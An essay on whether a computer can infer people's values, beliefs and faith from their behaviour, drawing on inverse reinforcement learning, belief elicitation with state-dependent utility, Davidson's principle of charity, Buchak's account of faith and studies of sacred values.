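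Chan and colleagues simulated irrational people by altering parts of Bellman's equation. Some were too optimistic, some overestimated their control over events, and some looked only a few steps ahead. In small artificial worlds, a computer that understood a person's irrationality could sometimes learn more about their rewards than it could from a rational person. This happened for at least one setting of every kind of irrationality except the one modelled on loss aversion.

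They found a similar effect in a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars in much the same way whatever their preferences, so their driving revealed almost nothing about them. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead also merged, except those who cared a lot about speed, who went off the road to overtake. Watching the drivers who planned three steps ahead removed about half of the computer's uncertainty about their preferences.

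The benefit depends on having the right model of the person's mistakes. When the computer treated systematic mistakes as random slips, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward because she hasn't noticed a bigger one further off. A computer that assumes she has seen both will conclude that she doesn't much want the bigger one. The computer often did better when it knew what kind of mistake the person was making, even if it misjudged how strong it was.

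Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to these results, because Chan and colleagues told the computer how the simulated people made mistakes. They had good reason to use simulations. To check the computer's answers about real volunteers, they would have needed to know each person's true reward function, which they could only have found by making assumptions about the volunteers' irrationality. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) doubt that anyone will ever have an error-free model of human behaviour, and argue that the important question is how much error an inference can tolerate.

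### People who put off going to the gym

Hyperbolic discounting is a common mistake that causes trouble even when the computer models it correctly. Many experiments suggest that people discount delayed rewards in roughly this way, with value falling steeply at first and then more slowly. In one version, a reward is worth half its immediate value after one step, a third after two and a quarter after three. Bellman's equation instead assumes exponential discounting, in which each extra day of delay reduces the value by the same proportion.

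*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step later are worth 30. The person divides rewards one step away by 2 and rewards two steps away by 3. Before he joins, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. Once he has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and he would rather go home.

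What he does next depends on how he deals with the conflict. If he is resolute, he sticks to his original plan and exercises. If he is naive, he joins and never goes. If he is sophisticated, he foresees that he wouldn't go and doesn't join. The same values and discounting can therefore produce three patterns of behaviour, and someone who never joins a gym may want to be fit as much as someone who goes every week.

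Suppose the computer knows how a person discounts and how he deals with the conflict. Skalse and Abate prove that it generally can't work out what he would do if he discounted the future in another way, such as consistently over time. The proofs mostly cover activities that end after a limited number of steps.

Someone who counts tomorrow half as much as today might tend to stay late at parties for either of two reasons. He may enjoy tonight (3) and suffer for it tomorrow (−4), so staying is worth 3 − 4/2 = 1 to him. Or he may be bored tonight (−4) and glad tomorrow that he pleased his friends (10), so staying is worth −4 + 10/2 = 1. His behaviour is the same either way. If he gave tomorrow its full weight, he would go home early in the first case (3 − 4 = −1) and stay in the second (−4 + 10 = 6). People often have this more patient self in mind when they talk about what someone really wants.

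### Predicting clicks

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't limit prediction. Their computer already has Joan's whole policy, so watching her would add nothing. It can predict perfectly what she would do if the choir disbanded and how she would respond to any pamphlet, so it could even choose the pamphlet most likely to keep her at home. But it still couldn't determine whether staying at home would be better for her by her own standards.

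The computer couldn't learn her values just by asking her, either. Her answer is more behaviour, which the computer could have predicted. To treat it as evidence of her values, the computer has to assume that she is honest and knows her own mind. Armstrong and Mindermann note that even the order of the questions can change what people say about their values.

Online platforms face this problem in practice. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) point out that recommender systems predict clicks, although their designers hope to identify preferences, and people can click mindlessly. In another of their examples, a "smart" pantry watches what its owner eats to learn her preferences and restock the kitchen. If she finishes a packet of biscuits every night and regrets it every morning, a pantry that predicts her eating perfectly will keep buying biscuits. *The Inversion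 Problem* also notes that an algorithm that learns from a radiologist's diagnoses will learn the ones she made when she was tired, although the hospital wants her considered judgement. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that algorithms should infer the mental state behind behaviour. That requires assumptions about how people click, snack and get tired, which can come from psychology but not from a log of clicks.

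*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) asked young adult users of social media to curate their own news feeds, and compared the results with a feed designed to maximise engagement. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement feed less than a random feed did, which suggests that engagement was not even a rough guide to what they wanted.

*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested feeds based on what participants said they wanted. When participants described their wishes in an interview, they preferred the resulting feed 48% of the time, preferred a baseline feed 29% of the time, and had no preference 23% of the time. When they wrote out their wishes in a structured form instead, they showed no reliable preference for the resulting feed. The difference between the two methods was modest but statistically significant.

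These results are good evidence that engagement and stated preferences can differ, but they can't establish that the stated preferences are the true ones. Someone who fills her feed with long articles about foreign policy and then scrolls past them may be failing to live up to her values, or she may have chosen them only to impress the researchers.

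## Can choices show what a person believes?

If people may not say what they think, a researcher can offer them a bet. In work published between 1931 and 1954, Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage developed the idea that the odds a person accepts reveal her credences, as in the example of Joan and the restaurant. Overstating her confidence would cost her money, which it rarely does in conversation.

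Someone who dislikes risk might offer less for a bet than her credence implies. Many experiments therefore pay people in chances of winning a fixed prize. The person reports a probability, and a formula turns the report and the actual result into a chance of winning. Her overall chance is highest if she reports the probability she really believes.

Both versions assume that money is worth the same to her however the event turns out. Economists call this state-independent utility, where a "state" is one way things could turn out.

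### When money is worth more if your side wins

A party supporter thinks her side has an even chance of winning. If it wins, her friends will celebrate for a week and she'll want to join in, so money will be worth three times as much to her as it would after a defeat. What is the most she would pay for a ticket that pays £1 if her side wins and nothing otherwise? At a price of q, she either gains 1 − q when money is worth 3, or loses q when money is worth 1. She breaks even when

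0.5 × 3 × (1 − q) = 0.5 × 1 × q

which gives q = 0.75. A neutral observer with a credence of 0.75 would pay exactly the same. The two of them would also agree about every other bet on the result.

The problem is general. Let m(s) be a person's credence in state s, and let u(s, x) be the value to her of receiving x in that state. She chooses the option with the highest total

Σ m(s) u(s, x)

where the sum covers all the states. Now take any other set of credences n(s), provided that n(s) is positive wherever m(s) is, and rescale her utilities to match:

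u′(s, x) = u(s, x) m(s) / n(s)

When we multiply u′ by n(s), the n(s) cancels and we get the original total. Every option keeps its score, so the new credences and utilities predict the same choices. In the supporter's case, changing the credences from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.75 and 0.25 changes the value of money from 3 and 1 to 2 and 2. These are the neutral observer's credences and values.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any values can explain any behaviour, but only by including some very strange planners (ways of turning values into choices). Here, we can't identify the person's beliefs from her choices even though she reasons perfectly.

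*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) recounts that Savage admitted to the economist Robert Aumann that this problem was serious, but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". Some early theorists didn't think it mattered, because every combination of credences and utilities that fits a person's bets predicts the same future bets. That is a good defence if we only want to predict bets. But an investor who asks a property expert about house prices wants to know what the expert thinks will happen to them, not whether the expert will buy a house.

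### Beliefs that people care about

The assumption does little harm when the question is whether a coin will land heads. It is much harder to defend when the person cares about the answer, as people usually do in politics, morality and religion.

Suppose Joan's credence in her creed is 0.9. She also thinks that if the creed is true, earthly money matters only a ninth as much as it would otherwise. For a bet on a single claim, the general rule is

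p / (1 − p) = k × m / (1 − m)

where m is the person's credence, k is how many times as much money is worth if the claim is true, and p is the credence her bets suggest. Joan's odds are nine to one, and multiplying them by a ninth gives even odds. She is a firm believer who bets like an agnostic.

Nobody could sell her the ticket anyway, because nobody would know when to pay out. Moral claims have the same problem, since no future event will settle whether eating meat is wrong.

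Where bets are possible, they can fail to distinguish two effects of caring about the answer. In motivated belief, wanting something to be true raises a person's credence in it. In motivated betting, her credence stays the same, but her stake in the outcome changes which bets she will accept. For example, Democrats and Republicans usually give very different probabilities of who will win the next election. Tsakas (2021) points out in *Identification of misreported beliefs* that they may really disagree that much, or they may disagree less and exaggerate in opposite directions.

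The difference matters after the election, because a supporter who truly had a credence of 0.75 will be more surprised by defeat than one who had a credence of 0.5 and a stake, and perhaps quicker to suspect fraud. It also matters for persuasion. A reliable poll showing a close race should lower the first supporter's credence but not the second's. Tsakas makes a similar point about drivers, most of whom say they are more skilled than average. Those who believe it may take more risks, while those who are only boasting may not.

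### One extra question

Tsakas proposes a way to detect motivated betting without measuring the belief. After the supporter reports her probability, the researcher offers her a choice between two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives her a prize and her party a donation, and tails gives neither anything. In the second, heads gives her the prize and tails gives the party the donation.

The party gets the donation half the time in either case, so her choice affects only whether her prize arrives together with the donation. If the donation would raise her credence in victory from 0.5 to 0.6, the prize is worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 to her when it comes with the donation, and 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 when it comes without. She therefore picks the first toss, which reveals that money is worth more to her after a victory, and so that the probability she reported was too high. Someone who picks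 the second has reported too low a probability, and someone who is indifferent has reported her actual belief.

The researcher needs to know only that the donation helps, not how much. But both tosses have to be exactly fifty-fifty, and the person choosing must care about the donation only because of its effect on the election.

The test can also miss people who enjoy giving an answer that flatters their side, whatever happens afterwards. Political scientists call this cheerleading, and Tsakas treats it as one more way of having a stake in the outcome. But a cheerleader might value money equally whether her side wins or loses. She would then be indifferent between the two tosses, and the test would wrongly indicate that she has no stake.

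### Measuring a belief through a proxy

Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, suggests identifying the belief itself by asking about something else. His example is a woman whose husband has been paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological illness, and may recover within a year. Money would be worth more to her if he recovered, because they could spend it together. She is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money were worth the same to her either way, her indifference would mean her credence in his recovery was 0.90.

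The researcher now introduces a proxy, in this case a clinical trial of a promising drug. The wife knows that her husband is equally likely to get the drug or a placebo, but she doesn't know which he gets. The method then has four steps.

1. Ask her how likely it is that he had the drug, supposing that he recovers. She says 0.80. The researcher can reward accuracy with a bet that counts only if he recovers. She would then be comparing money with money in the same state, so it makes no difference how much money is worth to her there.
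2. Ask the same question supposing that he stays paralysed. She says 0.40.
3. Find the credence in recovery, r, that makes these answers consistent with the known 50% chance of getting the drug. Solving 0.80r + 0.40(1 − r) = 0.50 gives r = 0.25. This is her credence now that he might be getting the drug.
4. Work out her credence if he gets the placebo. The probability that he gets it and recovers is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05, and the probability that he gets it at all is 0.50, so the answer is 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.10.

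A placebo shouldn't change his chances, so 0.10 is also what she believed before anyone mentioned the trial. The insurance policy suggested 0.90. For both figures to be consistent, money would have to be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovered as if he didn't. That ratio is hard to believe in a real marriage, but Tsakas made up the numbers to show how the method works.

The method depends on four conditions. First, the wife must not care whether her husband had the drug once she knows whether he has recovered. This would fail if the drug had nasty side effects. Second, some result of the proxy must leave her original belief unchanged, as the placebo does. (Tsakas assumes that the husband doesn't know he is in a trial, so hope can't affect his health.) Third, she must accept the announced 50%. Fourth, she must think that the drug makes a difference, because otherwise her first two answers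 would be the same and any value of r would fit.

If the first condition holds, her choices can show whether the last one does, but they can never prove the first three. The method still needs assumptions, but the researcher can choose a proxy that makes them easy to believe. If there's no trial, the wife could hear that a doctor has predicted a recovery, and that there's a 50% chance the doctor is a charlatan whose predictions mean nothing. A similar story about a pollster might work for the party supporter.

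Small errors in the answers can change the estimate a lot. If the wife had said 0.45 instead of 0.40 in the second step, her estimated credence would have dropped from 0.10 to about 0.06. The estimate is also accurate only if she combines probabilities as Bayes' rule requires. Tsakas suggests that researchers could measure how people depart from the rule and correct for it, but that would take extra data.

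The proxy method doesn't work for Joan's creed, because the researcher would have to find out whether the creed was true before settling any of the bets. A computer also couldn't apply the method to an ordinary record of someone's behaviour, because nobody has asked that person the right questions.

### What tennis players think will work

Inferring people's beliefs is easier if we already know what they want. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players as an example, and consider it reasonable to give the server a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it.

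Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, studied serves to the receiver's left, right and body, using records of professional matches compiled by volunteers. They estimated how often each kind of serve succeeded, and also the success rates that the servers seemed to assume, meaning those that would make their choices close to the best available. The two sets of rates differed, and the researchers concluded that even elite players choose badly mainly because they misjudge their own and their opponents' strengths, and less because they plan poorly. They estimated that Rafael Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% by choosing better directions, as long as Djokovic didn't notice and adapt.

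Even though the reward was known, the researchers had to decide how far ahead a server plans. They tried three models, in which the player thinks about the whole game, the current point or only the current serve. The whole-game model fitted badly for most players, because their serves would make sense only if they were much too pessimistic about their chances. Of ten pairings of elite players, the current-point model fitted best for four, the current-serve model for three and the whole-game model for one. For the other two, a statistical description of the serves that assumed no particular goal or plan fitted better than all three models.

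Other errors in the model also distort the estimated beliefs. The fitting procedure moves these beliefs away from the real success rates until the observed serves look sensible. This is correct if the player is mistaken about those rates. But if she simply enjoys hitting aces down one side of the court, her enjoyment will appear in the estimates as a false belief.

Other researchers doubt that there is much of a mistake to explain. In theory, a player who varies her serves in the best possible way should win equally often in every direction, because if one direction won more often, she should use it more. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, examined nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates came very close to this, though women's fitted less well. Anderson and colleagues reply that earlier studies pooled serves that should have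 been kept apart, since the result of a serve may depend on where the previous ones went. When they also ignored previous serves, they could reject equal win rates on individual points for only two of their ten pairings, compared with nine when they took previous serves into account. So even in a sport with clear rules, an obvious goal and huge amounts of data, researchers' conclusions about whether the experts hold false beliefs depend partly on how they group the serves.

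### Why not just ask?

Joan could tell us what she believes, but we would still have to interpret her words. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we can't work out what someone's words mean without also working out what they believe.

Davidson imagined a radical interpreter, who has to understand speakers of a completely unknown language from their behaviour alone. In an example he took from W. V. Quine, a rabbit runs past and a speaker shouts "Gavagai!" Perhaps the word means "rabbit" and the speaker believes he has seen one. Perhaps it means "hare" and he has misidentified the animal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that the sentences a speaker puts forward as true depend both on what they mean and on what he believes, and the interpreter knows neither. The speaker's desires matter too, because he might be shouting to distract the interpreter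 from his lunch. She has to infer his meaning, beliefs and desires together.

Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, has two parts. The interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are largely consistent and that he reasons logically. She also assumes that he believes what she would believe in his position, unless something she knows about him makes a mistake more likely. If she would believe that there was a rabbit, she provisionally assumes that he believes it too, and uses that belief to work out what "Gavagai!" means.

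Davidson didn't regard this as kindness, because he thought a creature whose behaviour showed no such consistency would have no thoughts or language to interpret. But it is still an assumption the interpreter starts with, much like the assumption that Joan is roughly rational.

Charity works best for remarks about things that both the speaker and the interpreter can see. The further a remark is from anything in view, the more ways there are to explain why a reasonable person might accept it. When Joan recites that she believes in the life everlasting, she may expect to meet her husband again, or she may mean that love outlasts death. A Catholic and an atheist who each ask what they would believe in Joan's place will get different answers. Joan's other remarks would help them decide. If she often mentions what she is going to tell her husband when she sees him, it is more likely that she expects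 to meet him again.

Davidson expected several interpretations to fit equally well, even given all the evidence. He thought these interpretations describe the same underlying pattern, so choosing between them is like choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius and doesn't imply that words mean nothing. This is reassuring if the interpretations differ only in how they divide up a sentence, but less reassuring if Joan expects to see her husband according to one and not the other.

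### Saying what you don't think

Davidson's interpreter starts from sentences that the speaker holds true, but people also say things they don't believe, as when they answer survey questions to cheer for their party. In *Partisan bias in factual beliefs about politics* (2015), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues offered Americans small payments for answering political questions correctly or for admitting that they didn't know. The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers shrank sharply, which suggests that some of the original disagreement was insincere.

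The payments made cheerleading more expensive, but they don't guarantee that the remaining answers were sincere. A respondent who distrusts official statistics may give the official figure because she expects the researchers to mark it as correct. For questions about future elections, payments also bring back the supporter's problem, because the money may be worth more to a respondent if her side wins.

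Fear can distort answers more than loyalty does. The economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when people misrepresent what they want because of social pressure. People can hide their beliefs for the same reason, as the Muscovite who disapproved of Stalin's purges did. Each person's silence makes it harder for others to speak, so public statements can change completely while private opinions stay the same.

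All ten members of a parish council could privately think the vicar should resign and still say nothing. If the first will speak against him whatever the others do, the second once one person has spoken, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, then all ten will speak against him at the next meeting. But if only the first member changes, and she too waits for someone else to begin, nobody will speak, and a computer that reads the minutes will find no evidence that anyone wants him to go.

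## Can faith and commitment be read from behaviour?

Faith and commitment are harder to infer from behaviour than a belief someone keeps to themselves, because they consist partly in how a person would respond to evidence, temptation or boredom they haven't yet faced.

### Leaving the envelope shut

Buchak (2012), in *Can it be Rational to have Faith?*, describes a man who comes across an envelope. He knows it contains evidence that will either clear his wife of an affair or suggest that she is having one. He seems to have faith in her if he leaves it shut, but not if he opens it.

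Buchak bases a definition of faith on cases like this one. A person has faith that a claim is true and expresses it by some act, such as staying married. The act must be a risk, better than some alternative if the claim is true and worse if it is false. The person must also prefer committing to the act now to seeing more evidence and then deciding.

Two people can hold the same beliefs and do the same thing when only one of them has faith. In Buchak's example, Ann and Erin each have a credence of 0.9 that Dan can keep a secret, and both have the same amount to lose if he can't. Ann tells him her secret. Erin first asks someone else about Dan, hears that he's reliable, and then tells him hers. Only Ann acted on faith, but a record of who told Dan a secret wouldn't show the difference.

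A log of enquiries would distinguish them, though it could mislead in other cases. A Christian apologist may search the historical evidence for the resurrection for something to convince a doubter, and go to church every week whatever he finds. Buchak still counts him as having faith because his churchgoing doesn't depend on the search.

Faith seems to differ from a credence of 1, and from acting as if one were certain, though either would be a simpler way to represent it. Buchak points out that a person who acted as if certain that God exists would stake a million dollars on it to win a penny. Religious ethics doesn't seem to ask for that, even of the very devout. People who act on faith also tend to feel that they are taking a risk, which they wouldn't if they were certain.

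### Why turn down free evidence?

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers expected utility, the average value of an option weighted by the probability of each outcome. Suppose a person can choose an act a now, or first make an observation with possible results e. Good's theorem is

Σ P(e) max EU(a | e) ≥ max Σ P(e) EU(a | e)

where both maxima are over the available acts. The left-hand side is the value of looking first, when she can pick the best act for each result. The right-hand side is the value of choosing now, when one act has to do for all of them. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, sums up the proof in a line: the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare it to tax policy. A government that can choose the best tax regime for each American state will do at least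 as well as one that has to impose a single regime on the whole country.

In Buchak's numerical example, telling Dan a secret is worth 10 to Ann if he keeps it and 0 if he doesn't, and keeping it to herself is worth 1. If the probability that he will keep it is 0.9, telling him now has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 = 9. If she could first consult someone who was never wrong about Dan, she would tell him only if he would keep the secret, and her expected utility would be 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1, a gain of only 0.1.

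An informant who is right 90% of the time would add nothing. After a bad report, Ann's credence in Dan would fall to 0.5, so telling him would still be worth 5, and she'd go ahead. Under the theorem, she may refuse free evidence only if it couldn't change her decision.

Now suppose a computer observes that the husband has left his envelope shut, and assumes that he maximises expected utility. To keep the sums simple, let the envelope settle the matter. If p is his credence that his wife is faithful, opening it improves his prospects by

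(1 − p) × (M − L)

where M is the value to him of leaving an unfaithful wife and L is the value of staying with her unawares. This is positive unless he's certain of her or would rather not leave in any case. The computer therefore has to explain the shut envelope by one of those, by a hidden cost of opening it, or by a slip.

Suppose M − L is 10, and the computer assigns equal prior probability to two husbands, a doubter with a credence of 0.6 and a confident man with a credence of 0.99. Opening the envelope is worth 4 units to the doubter and 0.1 to the confident man. Under the softmax rule with σ at 1, the doubter leaves it shut about 2% of the time and the confident man about 48%. If the husband leaves the envelope shut, the computer's probability that he is the confident man rises from 0.5 to 0.96. If he leaves a second such envelope shut, it rises to 0.999.

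But he may have faith despite his doubts. Buchak's definition sets no minimum credence, so a man whose credence is 0.6 can prefer to commit himself without looking for more evidence. The computer would then have modelled his commitment as confidence, and would wrongly predict, for example, that he would bet heavily on his wife's fidelity and need no reassurance.

People also decline evidence for reasons that involve no faith. Schwarz gives the example of someone who wants to read a crime novel and refuses a free plot summary, because knowing the villain would spoil it. Good's theorem doesn't cover her, since it assumes that learning a fact doesn't change what the options are worth. Ahmed and Salow have a stranger case. A clock has 60 positions but no markings, and a glance at it narrows the position to the right one and its two neighbours. Before looking, you are offered bets on whether the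 position is odd or even, each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar. If the hand is at 53, you are left with 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even, so you will back even and lose. The same happens wherever the hand is, and anyone who knows this should refuse to look. (The example depends on a disputed claim, that you can have evidence without knowing exactly what evidence you have.)

### When it makes sense to stop looking

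Buchak thinks that faith can be rational, most commonly because waiting for more evidence would make things worse. A marriage proposal may come with an ultimatum, and a van full of injured patients can't wait for a mechanic. Even a short delay can be enough to make faith rational. An informant who was right 99% of the time would raise Ann's expected utility only from 9 to 9.018. If asking him meant reaching Dan a day later, and that lowered the value of confiding in a trustworthy friend by just 0.03, Ann would do better not to ask.

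The other conditions that favour faith are a high initial credence and the prospect that any evidence against the claim will be inconclusive. Inconclusive evidence can mislead a person into forgoing an act that would have turned out well. Buchak infers that faith is more likely to be rational when a person's credence already rests on a large body of evidence, because one more item will rarely overturn it. She is more doubtful about the seemingly obvious reason that checking up on people hurts them. She suspects that they are usually hurt by the low opinion of them that the checking reveals.

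None of this would justify refusing free evidence. To justify that, Buchak departs from standard theory and argues that it can be rational to give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Suppose Ann weights each possible improvement by the square of her probability of getting at least that much. Telling Dan now is then worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 to her. She could first ask a free informant who is right 96% of the time. A bad report would lower her credence to 0.27, and she would keep quiet, because 0.27² × 10 is less than the 1 that keeping quiet is worth. Asking is worth only about 7.7 to her, so she would rather tell Dan without asking.

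An ordinary expected-utility maximiser in Ann's position would tell Dan even after the bad report, so she wouldn't care whether she heard it. A computer that used expected-utility theory would therefore predict indifference where Ann has a definite preference, and it could detect the error only if she gave something up to avoid the report. But even on Buchak's more permissive theory, the husband has no good reason to leave his envelope shut if opening it is free and will give him conclusive evidence. He may still leave it shut, so a system that models people has to allow for irrational faith.

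In a symposium on the paper, Goldberg and Dougherty (2012) both asked whether Buchak had left something out. Goldberg noted that equally clever and well-informed people have disagreed about religion for centuries. If a believer treats this disagreement as evidence, her credence may fall too low for faith to be rational. Dougherty argued that someone who stakes everything on a friend may be showing how much he cares rather than how sure he is. He may stand by the friend despite real evidence of betrayal because he thinks it far worse to desert an innocent friend than to stand by a guilty one. On this view, the husband's choice to leave the envelope shut is mainly evidence about his values. The party supporter's bets raised a similar problem, since they reflected both her credence and her stake in the result.

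### Carrying on when the feeling has gone

Howard-Snyder and McKaughan (2022), in *Theorizing about faith with Lara Buchak*, reject the idea that faith closes a person to evidence. A wife might open an envelope containing evidence about her husband because she expects it to vindicate him. She could be committed to the marriage and still be open to leaving if the contents were bad enough.

Howard-Snyder and McKaughan propose instead that faith is resilient reliance. To have faith that something is true, a person has to want it to be true, have some positive view of its truth, and as a result be disposed to rely on it despite challenges. The positive view doesn't have to be belief, but they leave open whether faith could survive a credence very close to 0.

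Opening the envelope to decide whether to stay rules out faith under Buchak's original definition but may express faith under Howard-Snyder and McKaughan's. Behavioural data can't settle that disagreement, so anyone building a faith detector has to choose a definition before collecting data.

The two sides agree more about what happens afterwards. In *Faith and Steadfastness in the Face of Counter-evidence*, Buchak (2017) set out to explain why faith resists new evidence, and her later theory includes a willingness to follow through on a risky act when the evidence turns against it. Howard-Snyder and McKaughan add that evidence isn't the only thing that tests faith. In C. S. Lewis's *The Screwtape Letters*, a recent convert goes through a dull period in which prayer and duty lose their appeal. If he keeps praying, he shows a resilience that a model of belief revision would miss, because he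 has learned nothing new about God that would lead him to revise his beliefs.

The best evidence of this kind of faith would come from difficult periods. We can learn more about Joan's faith from the two months after her husband's funeral than from three years of contented Sundays, provided that we also know how she felt during those months. Otherwise, we can't tell from the log whether her faith was resilient or her life was easy. A short observation could also lead us to miss faith that is there. Howard-Snyder and McKaughan compare faith to love, which doesn't stop during a furious row.

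Some faith is better described as trust in a person. Howard-Snyder and McKaughan argue that faith in someone can't be reduced to faith that certain facts are true. Dougherty thinks that trust in persons comes first, and that it presupposes some facts. A man who trusts his wife to stand by him assumes that she isn't a cyborg, but his trust doesn't support that assumption. Likewise, Joan's prayers may show that she trusts God to help her, which presupposes that God exists. Inferring her credence that God exists from how often she prays would confuse her trust with what it presupposes.

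Trusting someone can also help make them trustworthy. Howard-Snyder and McKaughan cite Ryan Preston-Roedder's observation that people who see that someone has faith in them have an extra reason to live up to it. A husband's trust may therefore be part of why his wife deserves it, and a computer that predicted her conduct from her own record would not account for the effect of his trust.

### Is religious belief a different attitude?

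The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen, in *Religious credence is not factual belief* (2014), argues that many religious people hold their doctrines with a distinct attitude, which he calls "religious credence" (he doesn't mean a probability). Joan's factual belief that the chemist shuts at five guides her on any day of the week, and she would stop believing it if she found the shop open at six. Religious credence, according to Van Leeuwen, guides people mainly in certain settings, such as worship, and doesn't give way to ordinary evidence in the same way.

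His evidence includes a study by the anthropologist Rita Astuti and the psychologist Paul Harris in Madagascar. They told villagers about a man who had died and asked which of his capacities still worked. Villagers were more likely to say his mind still worked if the story mentioned his tomb than if it mentioned a hospital. In another study, Deepak Malhotra of Harvard Business School found that religious people responded more than others to appeals for charity, but only on days when they attended worship.

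Critics accept that settings matter but dispute the explanation. Neil Levy replied in 2017 that ordinary factual beliefs depend on context too. Maarten Boudry and Jerry Coyne objected that many believers make great personal sacrifices to act on their doctrines, well away from any ritual. The studies don't establish whether a tomb triggers a special attitude or simply reminds people of something they believe all the time, as passing the chemist reminds Joan of her prescription.

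Under either explanation, a system that models Joan should not assume that what she says in church on Sunday will predict what she does at work on Tuesday. The disagreement matters more if someone wants to change her mind. If Van Leeuwen is right, historical evidence against a miracle may not affect her religious life, but moving to a town with no church might.

### When money makes an offer worse

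A sacred value is one that a person refuses to trade for money or other material goods. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested how people respond to offers of such a trade. They surveyed about 600 Israeli settlers, more than 500 Palestinian refugees and about 700 Palestinian students. They classed an issue as sacred to a participant who said that no benefit, however great, could justify a concession on it. For settlers the issue was giving up land, and for refugees it was the right of return.

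The researchers then randomly assigned each participant one of three hypothetical peace deals. The basic deal required the concession. The second added a material benefit, such as money, for the participant's own side. The third added a symbolic concession by the enemy over one of its own sacred values. Among people who held the issue sacred, the material benefit increased anger and support for violent opposition, while the symbolic concession, which had no cash value, reduced both.

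Suppose a model gives every value a price. The worth of a deal to a settler would be

U = peace + w × money − land

where w is positive because people like money. Adding money must raise U and lower opposition. Making the land more precious doesn't help, because however large the last term is, the money still pushes in the right direction. Even if the land is infinitely valuable, the money should make no difference, and the experiments found that it made things worse.

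A richer model can fit the result by subtracting a penalty, k, when a sacred thing is exchanged for payment. If k is greater than w × money, the deal with money is worse than the same deal without it. There is a reason for such a penalty, since accepting the money turns a painful sacrifice into a sale. But a programmer who adds a new penalty after each surprise can fit anything. The penalty also has to predict something else, such as less anger if the same money came as aid that didn't depend on the concession. The effect of the symbolic gesture gives some independent support, because it also suggests that people were responding to what the deal meant.

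These were survey answers about hypothetical deals, and someone outraged by an offer on paper might accept it in a real negotiation. They are still strong evidence that a bigger incentive doesn't always soften opposition.

### Missing from the model or missing from the record?

Some researchers hope to explain faith by studying believing as a mental process, which they call "credition". *Belief networks as complex systems* (Lumbreras and Oviedo, 2020) uses the term for the functions that let a person trust her own probabilistic picture of the world. Vestrucci and colleagues describe a model of credition with four parts. One fits new perceptions and ideas into an existing network, one turns beliefs into action, one keeps beliefs stable when circumstances change, and one regulates the interplay of thought and emotion.

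Lumbreras and Oviedo treat a person's beliefs as a complex system, in which many interacting parts produce behaviour that is hard to predict from any one of them. On this view, according to Vestrucci and colleagues, changing a belief takes more information than confirming it, but in a crisis a change in one belief can spread to many others. That would explain why somebody might dismiss objections to her religion for twenty years and then lose her faith in a month. A computer model that extrapolated linearly from those twenty years would fail to predict the loss.

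This framework has had few tests so far. Lumbreras and Oviedo call their paper exploratory and don't fit the framework to anyone's behaviour. Their comparison of human belief with neural networks is also dated, because it relied on networks that might fail to recognise a car in the dark if trained on photographs taken in sunshine. But they identify a problem that a bigger network doesn't automatically solve. People's existing beliefs filter their experience and determine which features of it seem relevant. If Joan recovers from an illness after praying, she may count it as evidence for God, while her doctor counts it as evidence that the antibiotics worked. To predict how much the recovery will change her belief in God, a computer needs an estimate of how likely she thinks it would have been if God didn't exist, and that depends on many of her other beliefs.

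Vestrucci and colleagues also discuss logical notation for beliefs, in which a formula can represent Joan's belief in some claim, or her belief that she believes it. Religious content poses no special obstacle. When Oppenheimer and Zalta gave a theorem-proving program a version of Anselm's argument for the existence of God, the program found a proof that needed fewer premises than the human version. The notation is much worse at recording how much a belief matters, since "John is sick" gets the same symbol whether John is a stranger or the believer's son.

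Vestrucci and colleagues imagine a "believing machine" that forms beliefs from data. They doubt that anyone could translate commitment into an algorithm, because the machine would be indifferent to what it believed. They may be right that a machine couldn't have commitments, but representing Joan's commitment is a different task, just as a doctor can record a patient's pain without feeling it.

Much of what this task requires is easy to write down. Buchak's faith is a preference between committing before looking at the evidence and committing after. Resilience is a rule about what Joan would do after bad news or during a dull month. Van Leeuwen's proposal needs a variable for the setting, and a sacred value needs a penalty for accepting payment. But the relevant behaviour usually hasn't been observed, because people are seldom offered a sealed envelope of evidence about their spouse, and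 nobody has offered Joan money to give up the creed.

Joan's interpretation of events is harder to represent, because a programmer would have to describe a large part of her outlook rather than just add a variable. A commitment she hasn't made yet raises a further problem.

### Commitments that don't exist yet

Buchak gives the example of a man deciding whether to become a monk without conclusive evidence that God exists. Suppose that after long thought, his reasons favour neither the monastery nor ordinary life. Ruth Chang, in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013), argues that in such cases a person can give himself a new reason for one option by committing to it. If she's right, even a complete record of the man's reasons before he commits would leave out the reason he then acts on.

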